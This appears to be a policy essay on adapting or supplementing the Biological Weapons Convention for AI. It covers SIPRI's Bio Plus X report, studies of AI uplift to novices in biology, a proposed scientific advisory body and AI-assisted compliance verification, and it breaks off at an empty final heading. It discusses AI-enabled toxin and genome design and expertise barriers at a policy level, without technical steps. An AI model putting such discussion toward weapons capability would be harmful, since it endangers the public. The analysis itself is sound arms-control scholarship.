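# Adapting or supplementing the Biological Weapons Convention for AI: arms-control scholarship since SIPRI's Bio Plus X report

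## The convention and what SIPRI's Bio Plus X report found

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, also abbreviated BTWC) is the treaty that bans germ and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975, and now has 189 member countries, called "states parties". It has no inspectors and no standing group of scientists to advise members on what new biology means for the ban. Since about 2019, arms-control scholars have argued over what should happen to the convention as artificial intelligence, robots and 3D printers take over some of the work of biology. Some want to adapt it by changing its institutions, working practices, agreed interpretation or text. Others would rather supplement it with rules elsewhere, such as export controls, national law, screening of DNA orders and company standards, and many want some of each.

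### The treaty in brief

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. Barry de Vries, a lawyer at the University of Giessen, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) that states' reservations reduced it in effect to a promise not to use biological weapons first. The protocol also left states free to develop and stockpile them.

The convention closed that gap. Article I forbids states parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them. The drafters did not explicitly ban use, to avoid duplicating the Geneva Protocol, but later conferences of the states parties agreed that the ban covers it.

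Article I bans biological agents and toxins by purpose instead of listing them, a rule that lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. A vaccine laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium, but keeping more of it than vaccine work could explain is a violation. The ban also covers toxins unknown in 1972, including those designed by computer, if someone makes them without a peaceful reason. Breaches can be hard to judge because they depend on what a programme is for, and defensive research can look a lot like weapons work.

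Article III forbids states to pass biological weapons to anyone or help anyone make them. Article IV requires each state to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory, which is how the treaty applies to companies, universities and individuals. Article V commits states to consult one another when problems arise. Article VI lets a state that suspects a breach complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Article X covers sharing biology for peaceful purposes, and many governments of the Global South complain that richer states do too little under it.

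States parties meet in a review conference about every five years, with smaller meetings in between. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. A small secretariat in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, handles the paperwork and had three staff in 2019. The convention has no inspectorate like the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Negotiators tried to add a verification protocol but failed in 2001. The Ninth Review Conference in 2022 set up a Working Group to recommend ways to strengthen the convention, and its work continues.

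### How Bio Plus X came about

In March 2019, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies armaments and disarmament, published *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019). *Bio Plus X* examined how combining biotechnology with 3D printing, AI and robotics might help someone develop, produce or use a biological weapon, and whether existing rules were adequate.

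The three authors specialised in arms control and military technology. For other subjects, they interviewed officials and technical experts from companies, universities and research institutes, and drew on a breakout session at the 2018 Stockholm Security Conference. They also commissioned background papers from Elisabeth Bohm and Filippa Lentzos, from Eleonore Pauwels and from Sergey Zavriev. The German Federal Foreign Office paid for the work, and SIPRI presented it at a conference in the ministry's Berlin building. The report is a careful piece of expert judgement that contains no experiments and does not try to quantify risks. Its pages on the dangers of AI rely almost entirely on a 2018 study by the US National Academies and on briefs that Pauwels co-wrote.

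The report's central term is "convergence". Brockmann and colleagues found no agreed definition, so they defined it as a process in which technologies and disciplines move closer together and interact to differing degrees. They treated it as a spectrum, with chemistry and biology already far along it. Other pairs overlap only in particular applications, as 3D printing and tissue engineering do when a machine prints living cells. Under this definition, convergence can matter without producing a new discipline. This is awkward for governments because treaties and ministries are organized by type of weapon and by field.

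Bio Plus X found only a moderate risk from 3D printing. Printed laboratory parts or drone components could help somebody hide a weapons effort, but such equipment was mostly easy to buy already. The report found somewhat more cause for concern in robots. Automated laboratories can test far more variants than a person can, and "cloud laboratories" let customers order experiments over the internet. But these services asked for a formal tie to a company or university, so customers could not stay wholly anonymous.

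### Three risks from AI, and their limits

The most dramatic of the AI risks was a weapon aimed at particular people, whereas past programmes chose their victims only by location. Brockmann and colleagues described how an attacker with enough genetic and health data, and AI to analyse it, might one day design an agent that harmed only one person or group. But they concluded that this risk might be neither urgent nor major, because only a rich and determined actor could try it and anyone who wanted to harm a particular person had simpler means, such as firearms.

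AI might also make dangerous agents easier to develop by suggesting changes that would let a pathogen spread more readily or cause worse disease. But developing one would still require a laboratory, and turning a DNA sequence into a working virus and growing it in quantity were both hard. Most terrorist groups lacked the expertise and would struggle to get it.

The theft of biological data was the least exotic of the three. Companies were gathering genetic and health records, often storing them on cloud servers, and thieves could break in. Brockmann and colleagues expected most thieves to want the data for fraud, extortion or industrial espionage. They mentioned terrorists only as possible users of stolen records for personalised weapons, which they had just called far-fetched for most actors.

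Bio Plus X repeatedly describes expertise as a limit, and for that reason its summary warns against exaggerating the effect of all three technologies. Much of this expertise is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by doing a procedure and cannot gain by reading about it. For this idea, the report cites Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of biological weapons programmes. If the barrier has fallen since 2019, much of the report's reassurance no longer holds.

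### Why they called the frameworks "ill-equipped"

Brockmann and colleagues found four shortcomings in the existing rules. One was that treaty bodies and export-control groups were failing to explore the links between biotechnology and other fields, partly because their mandates did not let them. For instance, a laser in a 3D printer might already be under export control because of its use in conventional weapons, without anyone having considered how the printer could contribute to a biological weapon.

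The separate regimes also interacted much less than the technologies they covered did. In SIPRI's press release *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons* (2019), Bauer said that treaty structures and the arrangements inside ministries "do not correspond to today's technical realities". Governments and institutions struggled to understand new technologies well enough to decide how to respond. Much of the relevant work took place in competitive private companies and amateur laboratories, beyond the reach of rules written for state weapons programmes.

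The convention supplied many examples. Its review of new science depended on papers that governments submitted voluntarily, and the same few governments usually submitted them. Delegates had discussed drones and cloud laboratories without producing concrete guidance. The Implementation Support Unit had no role in the science review. In 2018 states parties owed so much in unpaid contributions that they had to shorten their annual meeting. Brockmann and colleagues also thought the convention was much vaguer about research than about development, which matters when the research moves quickly.

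The main conclusion of Bio Plus X was that existing frameworks were "ill-equipped to comprehensively address" the risks. The word "comprehensively" matters because the report found fault with the mechanisms for noticing and responding, not with the ban itself. The ban's general-purpose criterion covers new agents however people make them.

Bio Plus X divided its remedies into changes to existing instruments and new instruments, and addressed them to a long list of people. The last column of the table below shows whether each remedy would change the convention or work outside it.

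| Addressee | What Brockmann and colleagues recommended | Adapting or supplementing |
|---|---|---|
| Governments at home | A "Biology Plus X" working group across ministries; a map of relevant laboratories and companies; parliamentary studies of convergence; more outreach; company audits; research on detecting and attributing attacks | Supplementing |
| Governments within the BWC | A scientific advisory board; some decisions between review conferences; meeting reports that also record proposals without consensus; more say for outside experts; new ways to build trust over biodefence; guidelines on research open to misuse | Adapting |
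| Governments in several forums at once | Events on convergence at BWC and export-control meetings; talks on cybersecurity and customer screening for cloud laboratories | Both |
| European Union | Closer contact with the biotechnology industry and biosafety associations; firmer ethics requirements for projects it funds; investment in biosafety and biosecurity | Supplementing |
| Universities and academies | Compulsory courses on ethics, biosafety and law for science students; technology assessment across disciplines; joint work on codes of conduct | Supplementing |
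| Companies | Stronger self-governance, such as no-fly zones built into drones and lists of trusted customers for automated laboratories | Supplementing |
| Amateur biologists | Biosecurity workshops for community laboratories; competitions that reward responsible science | Supplementing |

Most of these proposals would supplement the convention. The rest would adapt it only modestly, without changing the treaty's text or creating inspectors. Brockmann and colleagues put particular weight on "soft" measures such as codes of conduct, education and outreach. This emphasis is perhaps unsurprising, since their report had already described a body that works by consensus and could not pay for its own meetings.

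### What AI can now do in biology

*Bio Plus X* describes the AI of 2018, which read X-rays, recommended films and found patterns in patient records. The report does not discuss chatbots that guide a beginner through an experiment, and it could give only a sketch of what are now called biological design tools, AI models that propose or predict biological sequences, molecules or functions.

Six years later, a US National Academies committee gave a more exact account in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). It found that AI tools could already design toxins, including some that might evade DNA-order screening, though it expected any harm from these to stay local. The tools mostly could not design changes that would make an existing pathogen more virulent, because good data were lacking, and none could design a virus from scratch. Someone would still have to build and test any design,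 and the committee did not think AI necessarily made that easier, although it expected better automated laboratories to help.

The committee's finding about viruses was challenged within months. In September 2025, researchers posted a preprint on complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, which they had generated with a language model trained on DNA. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes how they built the most promising designs and watched new phage particles multiply. The template was a well-studied phage that cannot infect humans. How new the results are is disputed. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, by the blogger eukaryote (2026), compares the work to tuning a model on 15,000 poems, 134 of them copies of one ballad, and then asking it for a ballad with the same opening. On that view, the committee's finding still holds, because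 the model was reworking something that appeared many times in its training data.

General-purpose models have moved into the field too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November 2026 that these models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, which used to require specialised software. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Binding to a target is far short of causing disease. But in 2019 Brockmann and colleagues could assume that anyone who used AI for biology knew something about both, and that assumption no longer looks safe.

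### Is expertise still a barrier?

Language models have made biology tasks done on a computer much easier for novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with language models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts using only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not using them to their full potential.

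In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half could use the internet and the leading chatbots of the day, with the chatbots' biological safety filters off. The others had only the internet. All of them worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus.

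Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core sequence, which is no real difference. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a slight hindrance to a large help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

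In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans gave a different explanation for this result, which a reader of *Bio Plus X* could take as confirmation that manual skill matters more than information. Working with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, and at the research institute RAND, they went back through the participants' chat logs and notebooks. They looked at one task that began with a choice between pieces of DNA, which needs no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials and only 12 had then succeeded, which made it look as if most had failed at the manual work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method, which makes the success rate 12 out of 29, or 41%.

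So bad advice from the models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. They concede that some of the people who made planning errors might have failed in the lab anyway, and their reanalysis covers only one of the five tasks. Still, it weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial and suggests that a result from mid-2025 is a poor guide to what a novice could do with today's models.

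Newer evidence from the laboratory is thin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a five-hour planning exercise in which novices used one of two AI models. The report concludes that neither model gave material help, but the exercise had few participants and one marked outlier, and the report acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant. Automation may matter more than coaching. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the instruments, so the person making the request needs less skill than before. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed, and Turner notes that the demonstration did not show a novice doing anything dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial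 Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes more generally that AI designs may not work, and that somebody has to synthesise and test them to find out.

### Vogel's doubts

Vogel, whose work informed the caution of 2019, still considers AI-enabled bioweapons a possible but "distant" concern. In an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, she is more critical of how people assess such threats. Analysts are starting to feed publications, purchase records and satellite images into AI systems to look for signs of weapons work. These systems can process only what someone has written down or measured, so they miss the tacit knowledge that mattered a great deal in past weapons programmes. They are also bad at working out what a government or group intends, and planted or missing data can mislead them. Vogel thinks experts pay too much attention to the technology and too little to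 how people and machines could assess threats together.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak give the most direct reply on tacit knowledge. They argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to handle laboratory instruments in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle but hold that the simplest routes to harm need only foundational skills. They note that American universities awarded some 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

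Rodriguez and colleagues are probably right that "tacit knowledge" is too imprecise a term to base security policy on. But the rest of their argument is hard to reconcile with the trial by Hong and colleagues. Half of the trial's participants studied a biological science, and they had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, yet only about one in seventeen finished. Bad advice from chatbots could explain some of the failures, but participants without a chatbot did equally poorly.

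On balance, the expertise barrier looks lower than it did in 2019. It has nearly disappeared for some kinds of design work but remains for laboratory work, and nobody can say with much confidence how high it is for someone using a model from late 2026. None of these measurements addresses Vogel's point about intent. A trial can show what a novice is able to make, but not the intended use, which Article I's prohibition depends on.

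## Giving the convention a standing scientific advisory body

Creating a standing group of scientific advisers is one of the few proposed changes to the convention that governments have nearly agreed on. As of early December 2026, negotiators had drafted most of the group's rules but had not created it.

### How the convention reviewed science

Article XII of the treaty requires review conferences to take new science and technology into account. In practice, the conferences considered these developments briefly every five years, with some short discussions in between. Outside experts were mostly limited to side events, away from the formal debate.

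Few governments submitted the voluntary papers on which the review relied. In *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025) found that only twelve states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, submitted papers on science, or on how to review it, between the review conferences of 2016 and 2022. Many delegations lacked the resources to do more, so what delegates heard about biology depended largely on which governments had scientists available.

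Criticism of the convention grew before the 2016 review conference. In *Find the time to discuss new bioweapons*, Dando (2016) warned that the convention risked becoming irrelevant if it could not keep up with biology. Tarini (2016), in *Keeping the Biological Weapons Convention relevant*, called the existing process "broken". Gregory Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos argued for reform in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2016. Brockmann and colleagues took up the case for reform in *Bio Plus X* and recommended a scientific advisory board.

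The general-purpose criterion keeps the ban itself up to date, but someone still has to notice when a new toxin becomes possible and work out what it means for laboratories, export rules or investigations. Koblentz made the same distinction in a later co-written article, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarised in 2022. The article praised the treaty's broad scope but called its updating mechanisms "no longer fit for purpose", and it urged willing countries to act in smaller groups.

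### The chemical weapons model

Supporters of an advisory body usually point to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons ban. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the board's 25 members serve in a personal capacity. Their terms rotate, and an informal balance of regions and genders helps the board look legitimate.

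The OPCW's director-general sends the board questions. Board members can also propose topics for the broad scientific review they prepare for each review conference. If a subject needs specialists, board members and outside experts form a temporary working group. The director-general then responds to the board's reports in official documents, identifying the findings that bear on diplomats' current business.

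Much of this work is unglamorous. Forman and colleagues describe a 2016 question to the board about the molecular structure of certain chemicals. The board identified no new weapon or threat, but its answer led the United Kingdom to update how it carries out the chemical treaty at home.

The comparison is weakened by the biological convention's lack of a director-general. Forman and colleagues suggest that a respected official from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs could reply to reports instead. That might get the reports read, but the official would have no inspectorate to use the findings.

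Governments also disagreed about who should sit on such a body. Richard Guthrie, who has long reported on the convention's meetings, describes two early camps in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). One wanted a panel of limited size, with members chosen against set criteria, and the other wanted a body open to experts from every state party. A small panel can write a focused report, but most countries would have nobody on it. An open body would let them all take part but may be too large to reach conclusions.

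James Revill, Alisha Anand and Giacomo Persi Paoli compared the options in a UNIDIR study of June 2021. They saw advantages in recruiting through an open call, where scientists put themselves forward, because it makes selection transparent and attracts a more diverse group. Governments have since preferred to nominate experts themselves. Forman and colleagues suggest that each government use an open call at home to find its nominee.

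### A trial in Trieste

By 2023 most of the discussion had moved to a hybrid model, with an open body to gather information and a small one to analyse it. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 science academies, tested this model with the US National Academies, using AI in the life sciences as the topic.

The organisers held an online meeting in November 2023 to stand in for the open body, running the same agenda twice to suit different time zones. For the small body, they invited 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste in February 2024, and 20 observers to join online. They chose people for their scientific credentials while balancing region, gender and career stage, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024). Participants wore personal name tags as a reminder that they did not represent governments.

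In Trieste, participants heard three briefings and then split into two groups to discuss how AI might help or harm cooperation and security. Jonathan Forman, acting as science adviser, drafted a report overnight for them to correct. The organisers thought a real advisory board would need about a month to do this. Forman was later lead author on the International Science Council's paper, so these two endorsements of the hybrid are not entirely independent.

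InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports the experts' conclusions on AI. They stressed that AI produces digital designs, and making anything physical still takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people. They considered protein design the most immediately relevant capability, because someone could misuse it to design toxins or infectious proteins. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a weapon with AI, and worried that excitement about AI could distract governments from older threats that might be easier to carry out.

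They also saw a difficulty particular to this treaty, since restricting access to AI tools might reduce the risk of misuse but could also limit the peaceful cooperation that Article X promises. They thought a temporary working group could examine such questions further, and suggested writing a plain-language primer for diplomats and making AI a regular item on the advisory body's agenda.

The organisers called the trial "compelling evidence" that the hybrid was feasible and beneficial, and denied that it was merely a political compromise. That seems too strong, because they selected the participants, ran the meetings and judged the results themselves. The online meeting was supposed to narrow the subject for Trieste, but the Trieste groups raised many of the same issues, with a similar spread of opinion, which is weak support for having two tiers.

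The trial showed that scientists from very different countries, with an Iranian and two Americans among the meeting's officers, could accept a common account of a contested technology within two days. It did not test the political part of the job, because the participants made no recommendations and no governments had to negotiate over the findings.

### Four years in the Working Group

The 2022 review conference decided to develop a science mechanism "with a view to establishing" it. To keep consensus, negotiators had removed most of the detail and left the Working Group to supply it. The conference made a parallel decision about a mechanism for international cooperation under Article X. Some delegations insist on equal prominence for the two mechanisms, so a dispute over one can delay the other.

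In 2024, many governments wanted to move faster by holding a special conference the following year to adopt both mechanisms. Russia blocked the plan near the end of the December session by interpreting the group's mandate in a way that the plan's supporters rejected. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, set out their own interpretation in a joint paper, but because decisions required consensus, they could not override Russia.

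By August 2025, most delegates who stated a preference accepted the hybrid, since it contained something for each camp. In the draft design that Forman and colleagues describe, each state could propose one scientist for a large Review Group, which would collect information and identify issues. A Reporting Committee drawn from this group would use the material to write a report with recommendations, and temporary working groups would bring in other specialists. To help the scientists choose topics, Forman and colleagues suggest scoring each from 1 to 5 on criteria such as urgency, novelty and potential for use in weapons.

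The Working Group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025 and continued into 2026. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) covers the February session, and *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) covers the August session. Delegates settled much of the advisory body's design over these two sessions.

| Part of the mechanism | Provisionally agreed by the end of August 2026 | Points of dispute during 2026 |
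|---|---|---|
| Review Group | Annual reports to states parties; a five-year compilation for each review conference | Whether states may act on the reports between review conferences |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 members; funding from states' regular contributions; a procedure for filling vacancies | Wording on regional and gender balance |
| Temporary working groups | A limited lifespan; 60 days' notice, or less if members agree; regular and voluntary funding | How to handle their findings |
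| Independence | Experts serve as individuals | What happens if an expert hides a conflict of interest |
| Leadership | Most of the text on appointing officers | Two phrases, one of them about consensus |

If the whole report fails, no state has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted. The secretariat calculated in August that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, but that is a share of the words, so it is a poor guide to how hard the rest will be to agree on.

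Two of the hardest questions are who should make decisions about the mechanism and where consensus should apply. Some governments want the annual Meeting of States Parties to have decision-making authority, while others would keep it with the review conference. Several delegates say that multilateral diplomacy depends on consensus, and others object that it gives each state a veto.

Other obstacles have little to do with science. Exporting countries want to keep control over sales of sensitive biological equipment and materials, while importing countries want a way to challenge refusals. Delegations also disagree about economic sanctions and a proposed cooperation fund. CBW Events reports that the United States opposed contributions to the fund from donors outside the treaty's membership. In August, the United States was also alone in rejecting compromise language on regional and gender balance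 among the scientists. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have objected to it as a whole.

Guthrie also points to staff turnover in delegations. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works, but by February 2026 routine reassignments had left perhaps a handful of them still taking part. Guthrie thinks some delegates imagined they could simply send experts a question and get back an answer to act on.

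Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process risked "imploding". A few delegates had privately begun to wonder about moving the work to another forum. The 1925 Geneva Protocol was an obvious candidate, because it has no equivalent of Article X and so would not require a matching deal on cooperation.

The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week. Even if they do, the 2027 review conference must still adopt the recommendations.

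### Objections to the design

Governments could ignore an advisory body's warnings, however accurate, and the body's supporters accept this. Speakers at the dialogues UNIDIR held in August 2026 agreed that the mechanism should remain strictly advisory, and they stressed that scientists need to translate their findings for diplomats. Forman and colleagues add that credible advice can influence governments at home, where most of the treaty's implementation happens. They cite a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of research open to misuse. Many of those governments could find a free, independent assessment useful even if the treaty's members never acted on it collectively.

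But the dispute over annual meetings matters for collective action. If only review conferences can take decisions, states might have to wait until 2032 to act together on a warning that arrives in 2028.

Politicised membership is a more serious worry, because governments will nominate the scientists. Under an arrangement that gained support in February, the mechanism's chair would compile a list of committee members for the review conference to approve as a package. Because approval would require consensus, one government could presumably delay the entire list. Delegates asked what would happen then but did not agree on an answer.

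The draft that Forman and colleagues examined called for the experts' reports to reach consensus but also to include minority views. They fear that diplomats will judge a dissenting opinion by the dissenter's nationality, so they would have the reports record disagreements without saying which countries the dissenters come from. Several speakers at UNIDIR's dialogues thought an open record of dissent could be more useful than forced agreement. That seems right for AI, where specialists disagree about how much a given tool helps.

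Some delegates complained that conflict-of-interest declarations mean little if nobody punishes false ones. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, replies in CBW Events that experts take declarations seriously because a false one could lose them future work and funding. This argument is more reassuring about university scientists than about employees of a defence laboratory, whose careers depend on the government that nominated them.

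A lack of money could weaken the new committee even if no one openly opposed it. The committee would rely on the same state contributions that fell short in 2018. Online meetings would save money, but some delegates value meeting in person. In February, delegates agreed to expand the secretariat but left the number of new staff blank. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) cautions that new mechanisms will matter only if states have the resources and expertise to use them.

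An annual report could also correct outdated assessments sooner than a review every five years. The Trieste report listed as a limitation that protein design tools did not extend to systems as complex as viruses. Nineteen months later, researchers posted their work on AI-generated phage genomes. However novel one considers that result, the stated limitation needed revisiting. Temporary groups should be able to respond even faster than an annual report, provided that governments do not make them hard to convene.

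UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit already do some of this work informally, through a series of technical briefs in which specialists explain AI, cybersecurity and quantum science to diplomats. These sessions can cover new developments quickly because they need no treaty decision, but they do not give states parties an agreed assessment to work from.

A treaty body will not keep up with every new AI model, and Forman and colleagues doubt that it should try. They warn against turning attention to each breakthrough, because biological weapons can be made without cutting-edge technology.

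## Using AI to check and report compliance

A scientific advisory body could tell governments what new biology makes possible, but not whether anyone was using it to make weapons. That takes verification, meaning agreed procedures for determining whether a state is complying with a treaty, and the convention has no such procedures. In September 2025 the United States, which had rejected the last serious attempt to create them, offered to build an AI system for verification.

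### Why the convention has no verification

Britain wrote the early drafts of the treaty and doubted from the start that anyone could verify it. In UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), Filippa Lentzos of King's College London quotes a British minister who told disarmament negotiators in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was impossible. Nuclear inspectors can measure a country's uranium and compare it with its records, but bacteria multiply. Revill's *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024) cites a 1990s warning that a stock below any agreed limit could exceed it within hours. Equipment is a poor guide too, because vaccine makers and weapons makers can use the same machines. Inspectors would also have many places to look, since Revill counts some 17,000 institutions that published biology papers in 2022.

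As a partial substitute, the British proposed that the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. Under the final text, complaints went to the Security Council instead, where both superpowers had a veto. This mattered in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States and Britain suspected a leak from a weapons facility, while the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Nobody took the case to the Council, probably because the Soviet Union would have vetoed an investigation, and private talks resolved very little. Russia acknowledged the Soviet weapons programme only in 1992.

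By then governments had asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study the technical options. It assessed 21 measures, including satellite surveillance and audits of records, and concluded in 1993 that none would work alone but that some combinations could. Negotiations on a verification protocol followed. Its main supporters wanted states to declare their relevant facilities, accept routine visits and allow short-notice investigations of suspicious sites. The negotiators never came close to agreeing on a text, and their last working draft had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets marking disputed wording.

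In July 2001 the United States rejected the chair's compromise draft of the protocol, arguing that the protocol would undermine American biodefence, the drug industry and export controls. Other governments blamed Washington for the collapse of the talks, but Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, note that other major powers shared some of its concerns. Two of the three took part in the negotiations, and they doubt that the compromise would have increased confidence in the treaty much.

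### Smaller steps

Lentzos argued in 2019 that states could salvage parts of the protocol without reviving the whole. Four parts of the protocol dealt with verification: consultations, declarations, visits and investigations. Consultations already existed under Article V, and states could expand the annual reports they exchange into proper declarations. A separate UN mechanism existed for investigating alleged attacks, but nobody had yet used it for a biological case.

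Voluntary visits had already begun. In 2016, for example, Germany invited 20 international experts to a military microbiology institute in Munich, and they wrote an assessment of its compliance. Lentzos's UNIDIR paper recommends that a few willing countries try such measures, improve them through use and put them into a binding agreement once everyone knows what they involve. She accepts that voluntary exercises are limited as verification, because a government with something to hide can choose not to invite anyone.

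Revill, Borrie and Lennane wanted a second VEREX because verification tools had improved so much. Commercial satellite images showed details as small as 5 to 10 metres in the early 1990s and 30 centimetres by 2022. Sequencing can now detect unfamiliar microbes in a sample without the analyst knowing what to look for. Online databases make it much easier to follow publications and trade. But Revill and colleagues warned that even the best technology would be of little use unless states agreed on how to invoke it, and that small-scale work in a distrusted country might still escape notice.

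Talks on verification resumed in December 2023 after two decades. Russia and China were among the countries that supported some form of routine industry inspection, but the United States doubted its value. Cost is another obstacle. According to Revill, the convention's entire budget for 2023 was $2.1 million, whereas in 2022 the chemical weapons inspectorate spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, allocated over $166 million.

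### Trump's offer and the replies

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The passage on weapons took less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan with it.

On 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, gave some details at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested using AI to help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early and screen DNA orders. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by someone who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reports that DiNanno mentioned verification only in his closing paragraph and did not connect it to AI. When a campaigner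 asked how anyone would know that such a system worked, the officials avoided the question.

Fluegel (2025) is far more hopeful than the openly scornful post, though he also noticed that nothing followed the speech. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, he agrees that AI will not solve verification. But he thinks the technical dispute misses the point, because the US government had responded tepidly to calls for binding verification for decades, and now its president had raised the subject himself and Russia had called the idea "brilliant".

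Fluegel advises diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and use it to pursue things other states want. The United States could supply poorer countries with AI tools for medical research and treaty reporting, which would help fulfil Article X's promise of cooperation and promote American technology. This seems politically shrewd, though countries that distrust Washington may not want American software processing their laboratory records.

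James Revill, who heads UNIDIR's work on weapons of mass destruction, replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2025 with an article on how AI can and cannot improve verification. The Trench places the article among several responses that welcomed the interest in AI, urged caution and outlined ways AI might support verification or help with the annual reports. Revill had already written in 2024 that no verification system states could afford and accept would be certain to detect every weapon, but that several measures together could raise confidence considerably, and that even an imperfect system would be worth having.

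### From data to accusation

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025) of the US National Defense University give the most detailed account of what such a system might monitor: genetic sequences, wastewater samples, outbreak reports, orders for synthetic DNA, purchases of laboratory equipment and links between researchers. Others would add satellite images, scientific papers and the annual reports.

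A model would learn what is normal in these data and flag departures from it. It might flag a laboratory that suddenly buys far more growth medium, the broth in which microbes multiply, than its published work could explain, or a bacterium whose genes are arranged in a way that evolution is unlikely to have produced. Either flag would show only that something is unusual. A vaccine company expanding production would also buy more growth medium, and many legitimate laboratories engineer bacteria. Whether an activity violates Article I depends on its purpose, which purchase records don't show.

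When an AI model flags a laboratory as suspicious, someone has to judge whether the suspicion is justified. The inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons can ask a government for an explanation and visit the site, but under the Biological Weapons Convention each government assesses the others with its own resources. A government whose model flagged a laboratory in another country could request a consultation under Article V or complain to the Security Council. The accused government would want to know who had trained the model and on what data, and the treaty has no agreed standard for a satisfactory answer. The SIPRI paper *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) warns that AI introduced under these conditions could deepen disagreements.

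A formal consultation in 1997, which involved no AI, shows how hard it is to check compliance. Cuba had accused the United States of releasing crop-eating insects over Cuban territory. States parties heard both sides, and many were satisfied with the process, but they never settled whether the accusation was true.

In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, National Defense University researchers Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) argue that a trustworthy AI system would need to be built for the purpose, open to audit, under constant human oversight and backed by international standards. They would leave the final judgement on compliance to people.

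However, the university's 2025 essay points out that a detection system also reveals how violators get caught. They could then change how they buy supplies, or plant false data to mislead the model. So showing sceptical governments more of how a system works may also help a government that wants to cheat. Inspectors face this problem too, but they can look on site at something the host did not prepare.

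Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that AI cannot create a verification regime that states have not agreed to. States could have negotiated one in a new group proposed in the Working Group's draft report of December 2025. The group, open to all states parties, would have developed measures on compliance and verification, possibly including binding ones.

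### Why most alarms would be false

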